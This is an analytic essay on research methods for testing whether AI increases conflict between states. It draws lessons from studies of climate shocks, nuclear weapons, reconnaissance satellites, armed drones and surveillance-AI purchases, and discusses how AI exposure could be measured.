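This score averages zero over the century for every country, so a dry country does not score as more exposed than a wet one. This removes much of the problem of comparing countries as different as Norway and Nigeria. A study of AI could not use this method because AI has no normal level to deviate from.

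The study tests separately whether weather makes new claims more likely and whether it makes existing claims more likely to become militarized disputes. A study of AI could make the same distinction between starting new claims and escalating old ones. Fewer than half of all claims lead to a militarized dispute, so there are many peaceful claims to compare with the militarized ones.

The 2021 article reports that larger deviations and greater volatility raised both risks, mainly when they affected the state that wanted to change the status quo. In a 2019 conference version, which used deviations but not volatility, Schmidt and colleagues described their findings as mixed. The first part had 68,708 pair-years and the second had 6,679. The coefficients come from logistic regressions, which estimate changes in the odds of an event, and for rare events these are close to changes in its probability.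 They imply the following:

- **New claims to territory.** A challenger whose rainfall was one standard deviation above or below normal had 20–25% higher odds of making a claim. At two standard deviations the odds more than doubled.
- **New claims to rivers.** The challenger's rainfall had no clear effect, although rivers are where a theory of scarcity should work best.
- **Heat.** Across all issues, a challenger one standard deviation hotter than usual had about 30% lower odds of making a claim, the opposite of what the researchers expected.
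- **Militarization of territorial claims.** The odds were 54% higher when the challenger was one standard deviation wetter than usual, and 27% higher when the target was one standard deviation drier.
- **Militarization of river claims.** The estimates were too uncertain to use. The 95% interval for the challenger's rainfall ran from a 70% fall in the odds to a 47-fold rise.

Seven of the 64 climate coefficients in the two tables of results were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three. The finding on heat may also have arisen because the world warmed over the century while norms against taking territory grew stronger. Schmidt and colleagues listed both trends as topics for future work. Their sample also covers only some regions, and of the eight interstate conflicts in 2025, only the war between Russia and Ukraine was between states in those regions.

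The second part also has a weakness that a study of AI would share. Suppose 100 claims exist and 30 turn into militarized disputes. If AI then prompts 50 minor claims, five of which also turn into militarized disputes, the share falls from 30% to 23%, even though the number of disputes rises from 30 to 35. A study of existing claims alone could suggest that AI makes them less likely to turn into militarized disputes.

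### Droughts and fewer disputes

Other studies have found that water shortages make conflict between states less likely. Hamner (2008), in *Until the Well is Dry*, looked at countries that shared a land border between 1948 and 2001, using a monthly index of soil moisture in which zero is normal for the area and negative values mean drought. Where two neighbours shared a river basin and both were in drought, militarized disputes were less likely, and the effect grew with the severity of the drought:

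| Both states' drought index | Any militarized dispute | Violent dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Below −2 | 28% less likely | No significant change |
| Below −3 | 46% less likely | 54% less likely |
| Below −4 | 60% less likely | 80% less likely |

Hamner suggests that governments in a drought turn inward to deal with it, and found that they were also more likely to sign treaties on water supply. Koubi (2025), in *The Impact of Climate Change on Conflict*, likewise concludes that states have often cooperated over shared rivers. Abundance can cause trouble too, as when melting ice opens up Arctic resources that several states want.

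Devlin and Hendrix (2014), in *Trends and Triggers Redux*, also found fewer militarized disputes in years when both states had below-average rainfall, but more disputes between states with lower or more variable rainfall over the long run. *Trends and Triggers*, a related CCAPS research brief, calls the long-run conditions "trends" and the yearly departures from them "triggers".

I would put more weight on the triggers, because the trend estimates come from comparing different pairs of states instead of the same pair over time. According to Hamner, a 2006 study by Gleditsch and colleagues found the same split. Dry countries had more disputes, but a drought in the past five years made no significant difference. Comparing states that have a lot of AI with states that have little would also measure a trend.

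Hamner's estimates are probably less certain than they look. The data list each pair of states twice, once with each state as the possible initiator, and the standard errors treat the two rows as independent, even though a shared drought is the same in both. If the rows contained identical information, the true standard errors would be 1.4 times as large, the 28% reduction would no longer be significant, and the 60% reduction would be barely significant.

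### A warming world and rival states

Like global warming, AI is affecting most countries at once, so research on warming and conflict is a precedent for studying AI's effect. Gartzke's *Could climate change precipitate peace?* (2012) compared global warming with the total amount of interstate conflict since Europe industrialised, and found that conflict fell as the world warmed. But industry had raised both temperatures and incomes, and once Gartzke accounted for development, democracy, trade and international institutions, rising average income explained the decline in conflict better than warming did.

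The same mistake is easy to make with AI, in the other direction, because AI use and the number of interstate conflicts have both risen quickly since 2023. Gartzke's remedy of controlling for income would also work less well, because income is a bad control when AI itself affects it.

The study closest to the claim that AI amplifies tensions is *Disasters and the dynamics of interstate rivalry* (Lee, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022). They used data on rival states from 1900 to 2010 and a duration model, which estimates how long an event takes to occur. They found that sudden natural disasters shortened the time until the rivals' next militarized dispute. They argue that leaders who handle a disaster badly pick a fight abroad to distract the public. The effect was strongest where a state had serious unrest at home and several rivals.

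This is good evidence that a shock can make an existing rivalry worse. But because the sample contains only rivals, it can't show that disasters affect rivals more than friends, which is needed to establish amplification.

### Combining two exposures

A study of civil war gives each country one exposure, but a pair of states has two. Suppose a researcher scores each state's AI from 0 to 10:

| Pair | Sum | Gap | Higher | Lower |
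|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 16 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 and 2 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The right choice depends on how AI is supposed to cause war. The gap between the two states' scores matters if the danger is a shift in power. The higher score matters if one misinformed government is enough to start a war, and the lower score matters if the danger comes from automated systems reacting to each other. The sum fits a case where each state's AI adds to the risk separately, but it gives the second and third pairs the same score.

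*Artificial Intelligence for Conflict Management* (2007), a work on predicting disputes, describes a model that gives each pair of states the democracy score of its less democratic member, on the assumption that this state decides whether conflict occurs. Hamner's measure of shared drought similarly depends on the less dry state, because it counts a drought only if both states are dry.

The choice can decide the result. In the 2019 figures for territorial claims, the main rainfall coefficient was 0.361 for the challenger (*C*) and −0.260 for the target (*T*). Any such pair of effects can be rewritten in terms of the sum and the gap:

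0.361*C* − 0.260*T* = 0.05(*C* + *T*) + 0.31(*C* − *T*)

The risk rose when the challenger had more rain than usual relative to the target, perhaps because a good year gave it the means to press its claim. Using only the sum would have shown almost no effect in the same data.

When neither state is the obvious challenger, a researcher can include both the sum of the two states' scores and the size of the gap between them in one equation. This covers all four measures, because the higher score is half the sum plus half the gap, and the lower score is half the sum minus half the gap. If only the higher score matters, the two coefficients will be equal. If only the lower score matters, they will be equal in size with opposite signs.

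### Pairs that never fight

In a typical year of the 1990s, roughly 1 pair of states in 300 began a militarized dispute. Most of the other pairs had neither the means nor a reason to fight. For example, Paraguay and Laos are landlocked and on opposite sides of the world, so we can't learn anything about the effect of rain or AI from the peace between them.

Scholars therefore often keep only "politically relevant" pairs of states, usually neighbours and any pair that includes a major power. Schmidt and colleagues did this, and Hamner kept only neighbours. Restricting pairs this way suits a study of rivers better than a study of AI. Iran and Israel share no border and neither is usually classed as a major power, yet they fought in 2025 with missiles and aircraft. If AI extends the reach of weapons, it will also change which pairs can fight, so researchers should choose pairs by a rule that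 does not depend on AI and includes states within missile range.

Fixed effects for each pair of states would remove the influence of an old border dispute. But in a logistic model they also drop every pair that never fought, because a baseline risk of zero fits such a pair's record perfectly, whatever effect AI has.

A pair that fought once does contribute, through the timing of the conflict. Suppose its exposure was 1, 2 and 3 in three successive years and the conflict began in the third. If *β* is the effect of exposure, the probability that the conflict fell in that year is:

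*e*^(3*β*) / (*e*^*β* + *e*^(2*β*) + *e*^(3*β*))

This probability is one third if exposure has no effect (*β* = 0) and about a half if *β* = 0.5, so the late conflict counts as evidence that exposure raises the risk. Because exposure to AI has mostly risen, the method needs pairs of states whose exposure rose at different speeds.

A linear model with fixed effects keeps the peaceful pairs. If a pair's level of AI rose while it stayed at peace, that counts as evidence against an effect. But the model assumes that AI adds the same number of percentage points to the risk for Paraguay and Laos as for India and Pakistan, which contradicts the idea that AI amplifies existing risks. A compromise is to give a fixed effect to each state instead of each pair. This keeps a peaceful pair if both states have fought somebody, but it does not control for a quarrel specific to the two of them. Researchers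 should report more than one of these models, since they describe different groups of states.

### Pairs that share a state

A drought or a change of government in Russia affects every pair of states that includes Russia, so pairs that share a member are not independent evidence. Hamner allowed for correlation between years of the same pair, but not between pairs that share a member, such as Russia–Finland and Russia–Poland.

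With *n* states, each pair shares a member with 2(*n* − 2) others. The factor given earlier for neighbouring districts, with *a* again the correlation in exposure and *b* the correlation in everything else, becomes:

1 + 2(*n* − 2) × *a* × *b*

If exposure is the sum of two independent national scores, *a* is 0.5. With 195 states and *b* at only 0.02, the factor is 4.9, so the true standard error is 2.2 times the reported one. A test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time would give them about 37% of the time. Researchers can avoid this by using standard errors that allow for correlation between any two pairs of states that share a member. This correction works poorly if a few states, such as the United States, account for most of the variation in AI.

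### Why estimates for riots don't carry over to wars

Burke and colleagues' category of conflict between groups runs from riots to wars, so its average may not apply to conflict between states. Percentages are also easy to misquote. Koubi gives Hsiang and colleagues' 2013 estimate of a 14% rise in group conflict as the effect of 1°C of warming, but they calculated it for a change of one standard deviation in climate, which in much of Africa is well under 1°C.

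Applying the estimate to a different kind of conflict is a bigger step, because the causes differ. In Koubi's account, a failed harvest makes civil war more likely because poor people have less to lose by joining a rebellion and the government has less tax revenue to stop them. But lower revenue also makes it harder to pay for a war abroad, so the same drought could raise the risk of civil war and reduce the risk of war with a neighbour. Hamner's results are consistent with this but can't confirm it.

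Even within countries, the effect of climate shocks depends on the type of violence. *The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk* reports that drought generally has a stronger effect on riots and communal violence than on high-intensity civil wars. Unlike a riot, a war between states requires a government's decision and an army, so there is no reason to expect climate shocks to change the risk of both by the same percentage.

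The study of disasters suggests that unrest at home can still lead to conflict abroad, but a shock that acts through unrest raises conflict by a smaller percentage than it raises unrest. If a fifth of militarized disputes grow out of domestic unrest and heat raises unrest by 11.3%, disputes rise by only about 2.3%, assuming nothing else changes. Likewise, if researchers found that AI-generated propaganda increased riots by 10%, they would still need to know what share of wars begin with riots to estimate its effect on war.

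## What studies of earlier military technologies found

Studies of earlier weapons are more relevant to AI than studies of drought, because many of them measure conflict between states directly. But states acquire weapons when they expect a war, so new weapons and wars tend to occur together even if the weapons don't affect the risk of war.

### Buying weapons because war is coming

Suppose relations between two states are tense in one year out of five. Their chance of conflict is 5% in a tense year and 1% in a calm one, whatever weapons they have. One of them introduces a new weapon in half of the tense years and a tenth of the calm years. The average risk is then 3.2% in years with a new weapon and 1.5% in other years, so the weapon seems to roughly double the risk even though it has no effect. A fixed effect for the pair does not remove this bias.

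Hariri and Wingender (2025), in *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression*, found that states facing threats tended to adopt new weapons sooner. They dated when each state adopted 29 kinds of weapon, from flintlock muskets to armed drones, and measured the delay since each weapon's first adoption anywhere. With fixed effects for states and weapons, a state adopted a weapon 2.5 years sooner if it was at war at some point in the weapon's first ten years, and 3.2 years sooner if a neighbour adopted the weapon in that period. Wealth and material power had no clear effect in this model, because countries' rankings on both change slowly and the fixed effects absorb them.

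The result for war doesn't show whether the weapon or the war came first. A state that bought a weapon in year three and went to war in year seven counts as having been at war, so the weapon could have led to the war. The result for neighbours is better evidence that threats drive purchases, though shared allies and suppliers could also explain it.

The order of events is clearer for the breech-loading rifle, which soldiers could reload lying down. Only a few of Prussia's allies had copied its rifle before Prussia defeated Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866. By 1870 nearly every state had one. A researcher who looked only at what followed adoption would see that many states adopted the rifle just before the Franco-Prussian War, but would miss that earlier wars had led them to do so.

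### Nuclear weapons and the figure of 2.7 million

Many strategists expect nuclear weapons to prevent large wars but encourage small ones, because two states can skirmish more safely when both are confident that neither will start a nuclear war. This is called the *stability-instability paradox*. In 2009 the political scientist Robert Rauchhaus compared pairs of states that both had nuclear weapons with all other pairs and found support for both effects.

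Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, and were neither more nor less prone to smaller conflicts. Earlier work had implied that such pairs were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war, but Bell and Miller used methods they considered more appropriate. When only one state had nuclear weapons, low-level conflict was more common but war was not. Bell and Miller think this is because states expand their interests after acquiring nuclear weapons.

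The estimate that nuclear weapons make war 2.7 million times less likely was implausible. If a hostile pair of states without nuclear weapons has a 1% chance of war each year, the same pair with them would fight about once in 270 million years. In *No paradox here*, Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) count only 44 nuclear pairs between 1954 and 2010, with 1,115 pair-years of data. Even if none of those pair-years had contained a war, the data could have ruled out only an annual risk above about 1 in 370. But India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, and more than 1,000 people died.

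In *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation shows the critical necessity of reviewing*, Bell and Miller (2013) attribute the inflated figure to a computational error. Logistic regressions are prone to absurd figures when one group has no events. The best-fitting risk for that group is exactly zero, which no finite coefficient can produce, so the software may stop at an arbitrary huge number. Wars are so rare that a study of AI could easily have such a group, for example pairs of states that both have automated launch warning.

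Bell and Miller also controlled for earlier conflict between the two states, which matters because the states that built the bomb already differed from the rest. Bailo and Goldsmith scored each pair's conflict in each year from 0 to 6, based on hostility and deaths:

| Pairs of states, 1954–2010 | Pair-years | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has nuclear weapons | 513,622 | 0.01 |
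| One has them | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Both have them | 1,115 | 0.25 |

The 25-fold difference in average conflict between the first and last rows of the table reflects a few rivalries more than the effect of nuclear weapons. Most pairs in the first row resemble Tanzania and Turkey, which have little to fight about, while India and Pakistan were rivals for decades before either had a bomb. The table also implies that five of the 44 pairs in the last row account for more than four-fifths of that row's conflict, and 25 had none.

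Controlling for earlier conflict removes some of this bias, but including conflict that occurred after the weapon arrived can add bias, because the weapon may have caused that conflict.

*Does the Bomb Really Embolden* (2023) in turn attributes Bell and Miller's finding about one-sided pairs to their decisions to include every pair of states in the world and to use pooled regression, which compares different pairs as if they were alike. With methods that allow for differences between pairs, the emboldening effect was not robust, and nuclear states were instead less likely to be the target of disputes.

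Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, attribute the mixed results to which conflicts researchers counted. Earlier datasets overlooked indirect conflict, in which states fight through others, and pairs of states with nuclear weapons are significantly more likely to engage in it. If AI pushed rivals toward proxy wars, a count of direct clashes would show no change or even a decline.

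*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) studies only nuclear-armed states, which excludes irrelevant pairs such as Tanzania and Turkey. It compares pairs that have a stronger incentive to strike first with pairs that have a weaker one. In Trager's model, a stronger incentive makes conventional war much less likely. A similar study of AI would compare pairs of advanced military powers by how they use AI, which would exclude most irrelevant pairs but leave very few to study.

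### Building a twin for India and Pakistan

Bailo and Goldsmith took another route, called *synthetic control*. Since no other pair of states is much like India and Pakistan, they built an artificial one by blending several:

synthetic conflict(*t*) = *w*₁ × conflict₁(*t*) + *w*₂ × conflict₂(*t*) + …

The weights *w* are chosen so that the blend matches the real pair as closely as possible before the second state gets the bomb, both in its conflict and in 21 other characteristics such as military strength, trade and distance. Afterwards, the gap between the real pair and its twin is the estimated effect. They did this for three pairs:

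| Pair | Both nuclear from | Expected effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 1990 | More conflict | More than the twin |
| China and India | 1988 | Less conflict | Consistent with less |
| United States and North Korea | 2006 | More conflict | No clear increase |

The expectations come from a model by Robert Powell, in which a weaker state that cares more about the issue can use the risk of nuclear war to hold off a stronger one. Pakistan is such a state in the dispute over Kashmir. China and India cared less about their border, so neither had much reason to risk nuclear war over it.

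The main difficulty was finding similar pairs of states to blend. Conflict is so rare that 99.5% of pair-years score zero. To find between 17 and 27 candidates for each twin, Bailo and Goldsmith had to accept pairs whose level of conflict was up to 11 to 15 standard deviations away from the real pair's. Hardly any pairs are as hostile as India and Pakistan, and a blend of calmer pairs may not react to events as India and Pakistan would.

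Events other than the bomb could also explain the gap. The insurgency in Kashmir began in 1987, three years before the date assigned to Pakistan's weapon, so tension was already rising. The comparison case, built from other countries, does not include the Kashmir conflict and would have stayed calmer after 1990 whether or not Pakistan had the bomb.

Even the date when a state acquired nuclear weapons can be disputed. The United States said in 2002 that North Korea had possessed a couple of weapons for years. North Korea declared itself a nuclear state in 2005, tested a device in 2006, and in 2013 gave more convincing evidence of a warhead that could fit on a missile. Bailo and Goldsmith used 2006 and also checked other dates. The adoption of AI will be harder still to date, because software arrives through updates and produces no seismic signal as a nuclear test does.

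### Satellites that prevent surprise

Reconnaissance satellites resemble military AI more than bombs do, because they change what a state knows. *Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) examined militarized disputes with many casualties between pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. These disputes were significantly less likely if either the potential attacker or target had reconnaissance satellites, and the reduction was greatest when both did.

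They attribute the result to the loss of surprise. Most spying works only while it is secret. A government that learns of a spy or a hacked computer closes the leak, so whoever has the information is tempted to use it in an attack. But a satellite keeps working even when everyone knows it is there. The attacker knows that the target will see its troops gather, and both sides can take this into account when they bargain.

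This suggests that AI that finds tanks in satellite images would reduce the risk of war mainly if the other side knew about it. Much military AI is more like hacking a computer, because it depends on secrecy.

In a summary for the Lowy Institute, Early and Gartzke say that the result holds after they account for power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. They need these controls because satellites are expensive and the states that own them are unusual. The United States and the Soviet Union led in reconnaissance satellites and also had the largest nuclear arsenals, so it is hard to tell whether satellites or nuclear weapons kept them from fighting. Because few states have owned satellites, there are few cases in which a state had one without the other.

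In January 2022, Early and Gartzke applied their finding to Ukraine in an article for Good Authority, a political science site. They argued that Russia could not hide its build-up, and that Vladimir Putin might hesitate because of the scale of invasion he would need without surprise. Russia invaded the following month. One war can't refute a claim about averages, and they had warned that exposure does not always prevent aggression and that satellites show what an army is doing but not why. Everyone could see the Russian troops, but analysts still disagreed about whether Russia would attack.

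Early and Gartzke also offer an explanation for why researchers have found so little evidence that technology affects war. Like Lindsay, they expect the weaker side to concede, so the effect appears in a treaty and not in a list of conflicts. Consistent with this, Gartzke and Jo (2009) found in *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes* that nuclear-capable states were more likely to receive recognition from other states. A 2020 reproduction with the original data and code gave the same coefficient, 0.168 with a standard error of 0.033. This confirms the arithmetic but does not test whether important states attract recognition for other reasons.

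A study can also miss a weapon's effect if the stronger side becomes bolder while the weaker side becomes more careful. Suppose states A and B each have a 1% chance of attacking the other in a given year. A then acquires a new weapon, which raises its chance to 1.5% and lowers B's to 0.5%. The pair's total risk is still 2%, so a study with one row per pair would find no effect. Researchers can detect the shift by listing each pair twice, once for each possible attacker, as Hamner did.

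In Hariri and Wingender's data on wars, states that started a war with more advanced arms than their target won 89% of the time, while those with less advanced arms won 50%. Attackers were usually the better-armed side. This could mean that better arms encourage attacks, or that states planning an attack arm themselves first.

### Armed drones

Research on armed drones has concentrated on terrorism. Earlier work looked almost entirely at the short-term effects of American strikes in Pakistan. In *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive*, Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2022) used data for 2001 to 2019 on all eighteen countries that had armed drones. They used several methods, including country and year fixed effects, and found that armed drone programmes were associated with significantly less terrorism.

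Here the reason for buying the weapon could bias the result in the opposite direction. Suppose a country has 10 terrorist attacks a year, then 30 in one bad year, and buys drones in response. If attacks return to 10, as they might have done anyway, a fixed-effects model compares the calm years after the purchase with an average that includes the bad year, and attributes the fall to the drones. A study can guard against this by checking whether the number of attacks was unusual just before each purchase.

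Even a sound estimate of how drones affect terrorism would be weak evidence about war between states. Terrorist groups rarely have air defences, so drones can watch and strike them for years, while a state can shoot drones down, as Russia did with many of Ukraine's larger ones. Terrorists also can't offer the concessions that settle a dispute between governments. A drone programme could reduce terrorism at home and still worsen relations with the country where the strikes take place.

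In a master's thesis at Duke University, *The Small-State Drone Advantage*, Hung (2024) tested whether armed drones help small states avoid crises, using yearly data on pairs of states from 2000 to 2020. The thesis scored each pair 0 if neither state had used armed drones, 1 if one had and 2 if both had. With controls for military capability, income, type of government and alliances, each one-point increase was associated with a 0.9 percentage point higher chance of a crisis. The standard error was 2.3 points, so the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

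The link is not statistically significant, but this is only weak evidence that no link exists. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 3.6 percentage points to a rise of 5.4. Crises occurred in only about 4% of the pair-years without drones, so the data are consistent both with drones preventing nearly all crises and with drones more than doubling them. Hung suggests that drones may deter attacks on some small states and embolden others, so the two effects cancel.

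The way Hung dated possession is a bigger problem. Few records show when small states bought armed drones, so Hung counted a state as having them from the first time it used them in combat. This includes only states that had been in a conflict and leaves out any that bought drones and were then left in peace, which are the cases that would show deterrence. A study of AI would make the same mistake if it identified military AI from reports of its use in war.

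Adding the controls may also have removed the most relevant years, because the alliance data end in 2012 and small states mostly acquired armed drones later. The 2012 cutoff probably explains much of the drop from 3,182 pair-years to 1,560 when Hung added the controls. The model also has no fixed effects for pairs or years.

### A base rate for new weapons

Each of these studies covers one technology, and a researcher who picks nuclear weapons as the precedent for AI will expect something different from one who picks satellites. A fairer starting point would be a *base rate*, meaning how often disputes have increased after the adoption of a new weapon, across many such weapons. No study described here calculates one, but the data to do so now exist.

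Hariri and Wingender's Arms Technology Data is part of the Correlates of War project. In the dataset, a state adopts a weapon in the first year its armed forces or police use it, not counting prototypes and tests. France adopted breech-loading artillery in 1877 and replaced it with recoilless guns in 1898. The 2025 version draws on about 500 sources, and 0.4% of its 473,309 entries are missing. *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026) describes a version with 31 technologies in eight categories, including ballistic missiles.

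To estimate the base rate, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. For each adoption, count the state's militarized disputes in the five years before and the five years after.
2. Subtract the change over the same years among similar states that had not yet adopted the weapon.
3. Average the results for each weapon, then across weapons, and calculate how much the weapons differ.
4. Check whether disputes were already rising before adoption, and record which side started them.

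The last step addresses purchases made in anticipation of war. If disputes rise before a weapon arrives, the state may have bought it because of a threat, or rivals may have attacked to stop it from gaining the advantage. In the second case, the rival without the weapon should start the fighting. This evidence is only suggestive, because a rival that was already planning to attack would also start the fighting.

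There may be enough disputes to detect a moderate effect. Hariri and Wingender's analysis of adoption speed covers up to 1,064 adoptions, and the five years after each add up to 5,320 state-years. At the long-run average of about 0.36 disputes per state per year, that gives roughly 1,900 cases of a state in a dispute, or about 950 disputes if each involves two of these states. Detecting a given rise by comparing the years before and after adoption takes twice as many expected events as the earlier power formula gives, because both rates are uncertain. With 950 disputes, a researcher could detect a rise of about 13%.

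Treating the 1,064 adoptions as independent tests is optimistic, because dozens of states adopted tanks and fighter aircraft around the two world wars. The number of independent tests is closer to 31, one for each weapon. The list of militarized disputes ends in 2014, which leaves little time to observe what followed the adoption of armed drones.

The effect would probably vary between weapons, as it does with heat. If new weapons raised disputes by 5% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between weapons, the likely range for the next weapon would be from a 15% fall to a 25% rise, and about three weapons in ten would reduce disputes. A researcher could use that range as a starting estimate for AI and revise it as evidence came in.

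But the range would describe guns, tanks and aircraft. Hariri and Wingender included only equipment designed to kill, so the 2025 version leaves out radar and other systems not mainly used to kill. That version could serve as a precedent for autonomous weapons, but for AI that sifts intelligence or advises commanders, a researcher would have to build a similar list of information technologies, perhaps starting with the telegraph, radar and satellites.

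## Choosing a measure of AI exposure

Data on past weapons can supply a starting estimate, but a study of AI itself needs an exposure variable that measures how strongly AI affects each state in each year. Climate researchers could choose a measure easily because weather services had recorded heat and rain for decades. AI researchers can use government strategies, purchases, chip counts, new models or trade rules, but none of these has all the advantages of weather data.

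### What makes weather a good measure

Temperatures often rise in one country while they fall in another, so plenty of variation remains after fixed effects remove each country's average and each year's worldwide change. AI exposure may leave much less. Suppose state A has 100 units of computing power, state B has 10, and both double every year. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling is an equal step, the two states rise in parallel and the fixed effects absorb all the variation. In raw units, A gains 100 in the first year and B gains 10, so A's shock looks ten times as large. The study would then produce a result that depends on the choice of unit.

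Governments choose whether to adopt AI, unlike their weather, and in the past states have tended to adopt new weapons sooner when they faced a threat.

War affects what outsiders know about a state's military AI much more than it affects temperature records, because armies reveal their systems by using them. Suppose 20 of 200 states are at war, half the states in each group have military AI, and AI has no effect on war. Journalists find out about the AI of 90% of the warring states that have it, but only 30% of the peaceful ones. They would list 36 states with AI, of which nine (25%) are at war. Of the other 164 states, 11 (about 7%) would be at war. Someone comparing these rates would wrongly conclude that AI nearly quadruples the risk of war.

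Weather can plausibly lead to conflict, at least where drought ruins unirrigated crops. A measure of AI exposure should likewise match one of the ways AI could lead to war. The number of data centres in a country, for instance, is a poor guide to whether its leaders will act on a false report from a language model.

### Strategies, spending and drone strikes

The most direct approach is to record which states use military AI. The *Global Military AI Tracker*, a website last updated in June 2026, covers 73 countries and draws on press releases, government announcements, journalism and think-tank research. The site does not identify its operator, so researchers cannot ask how it classified a country.

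The site lists military AI activity in all 73 countries it covers, so a variable for whether a country has any such activity would have the same value everywhere and could not explain why some states fight and others don't. The selection rule makes this more likely, because the site includes large military spenders, countries with large armies and middle powers, then adds any other country with known activity. It also leaves out the United States and China, which removes 147 of the 2,775 pairs that 75 countries would form, including the US-China pair that most of the public debate is about.

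The site's record of strategies varies more, since 54 of the 73 countries have one. But it counts anything from a dedicated defence AI strategy to a national AI plan with security implications, and it gives only a current total, which a fixed effect for each country would remove. MacKenzie's *ARI releases new map tool to track global AI defense policies* describes a better source for changes over time, a map with a timeline of defence AI policies in 45 countries. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, runs the map and updates it every quarter.

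Even dated policies are hard to turn into a measure of exposure. France's defence minister presented an AI strategy in 2019, but the government did not set up the agency to coordinate the work until 2024 (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026, *AI Policies for Defense and Security*). A study could reasonably use either date, and the five-year gap is longer than the time since large language models came into wide use.

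Some policies also restrict AI, so a count of policies could give the highest score to the most cautious state. At a summit on military AI in February 2026, 35 of 85 countries signed a declaration on responsible use. The United States and China declined, so counting signatures would give the two leading military AI powers the same score as states with no military AI. MacKenzie adds that much of what governments have issued is non-binding guidance or political signalling.

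States also adopt strategies in response to rivalry. A SIPRI (2026) report on how armed forces buy AI describes militaries under pressure to speed up because of strategic competition and the lessons of current wars. Grantland and colleagues find that competition with China shaped American policy under both Biden and Trump, and that Russia adapted its battlefield software during the war in Ukraine.

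Spending might be a better guide to what armed forces have, but few governments separate AI from the rest of the defence budget. Chatham House reports that the United States invests about three times as much in defence technology as the European members of NATO combined, but that figure covers much more than AI and combines 30 European countries. Figures for individual contracts and plans are easier to find. The Pentagon's contract for the Maven targeting system had reached about $1.3 billion by May 2025, up 165% in a year, according to Vision of Humanity, and France plans to invest €2 billion in defence AI by 2030. But a contract isn't directly comparable with a plan, and both tend to grow when a government feels threatened.

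Patents record dates and countries. However, governments can keep military inventions secret, patent offices usually publish applications only after 18 months, and a state that buys its AI abroad may have no AI patents.

Counts of drone strikes are the worst candidate, because war itself produces the strikes. The worldwide count is also only partly a measure of AI, because it mixes drones that a pilot steers by hand with ones like Ukraine's Saker Scout, which can recognise 64 kinds of Russian equipment and attack after losing its radio signal.

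### How unrest drives purchases of AI

The best evidence that unrest leads governments to buy AI comes from police forces in China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with government contracts for facial-recognition AI. It compares each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, with itself over time, using prefecture and quarter fixed effects.

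When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its police and other security agencies bought about 0.20 standard deviations more AI in the next quarter. Purchases had been only slightly higher before the unrest, and the effect faded in later quarters. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras, which supply the images the software needs.

Something else, such as fast economic growth, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To check, Beraja and colleagues used weather as an instrument for unrest. They started with 18 weather variables and used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations that best predicted unrest. Many of these included whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, because weather matters most when people are already inclined to protest. When they used only the unrest that these combinations predicted, the estimated effect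 on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38. Weather could also have affected purchases through local incomes or tax revenue, but controlling for both made little difference.

A researcher who ignored this response would probably conclude that AI causes unrest, even if it has no effect. Unrest in one quarter has a correlation of 0.30 with unrest in the next, so unrest also tends to be high in the quarter when police buy AI. If the two figures simply multiply, this alone creates a link of about 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 standard deviations between buying AI and unrest.

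Beraja and colleagues found evidence that AI dampened a shock instead of amplifying it. They could not fairly compare prefectures that bought a lot of police AI with those that bought little, so they examined how strongly the same outside shock, weather that favours unrest, affected prefectures with different amounts of AI already in place. An extra standard deviation of police AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. This is close to the test that the amplification claim needs, which is whether a shock leads to more trouble where there is more AI.

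As a placebo test, they repeated the analysis with AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, and found no significant effect. But the two estimates, −0.23 and −0.04, differ by only about 1.5 standard errors if the errors are independent, so the placebo test supports their conclusion less firmly than the separate results suggest.

The pattern also appears across countries. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) searched company websites and news reports and found 1,636 sales of surveillance AI from 36 countries to 136 others between 2008 and 2021. In a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher, autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import surveillance AI from China. Their imports of Chinese arms followed a similar pattern, but their imports of other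 advanced technologies did not. Mature democracies showed no such response to unrest.

The estimates are only borderline significant, and the yearly data can't show whether the unrest or the sale came first within a year. The quarterly Chinese data are better evidence on the order of events. Neither study concerns war between states, but if governments buy AI in response to protesters, they probably also buy it in response to hostile neighbours.

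The trade data are still the closest thing to a ready-made measure of AI exposure across many countries and years. They would suit a study of whether AI lowers the risk of war by suppressing the unrest that might tempt leaders to start a conflict abroad, but not a study of military AI. They also end before ChatGPT was released.

### Counting chips

Advanced AI runs on specialised chips in large data centres, so computing capacity is a rough measure of how much AI a country can build and use. The research group Epoch AI publishes several estimates, which give quite different pictures of China:

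- **By location.** In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the AI clusters (large groups of linked chips) in Epoch AI's data, and China had 15%.
- **By destination.** Customs and production records, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises, suggest that since 2022, 72% of computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.
- **By owner.** Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025.

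The American lead over China is therefore five to one by location and seven to one by destination. The estimates cover different periods and chips, so they do not contradict each other, but a study of the gap between rivals would have to choose one.

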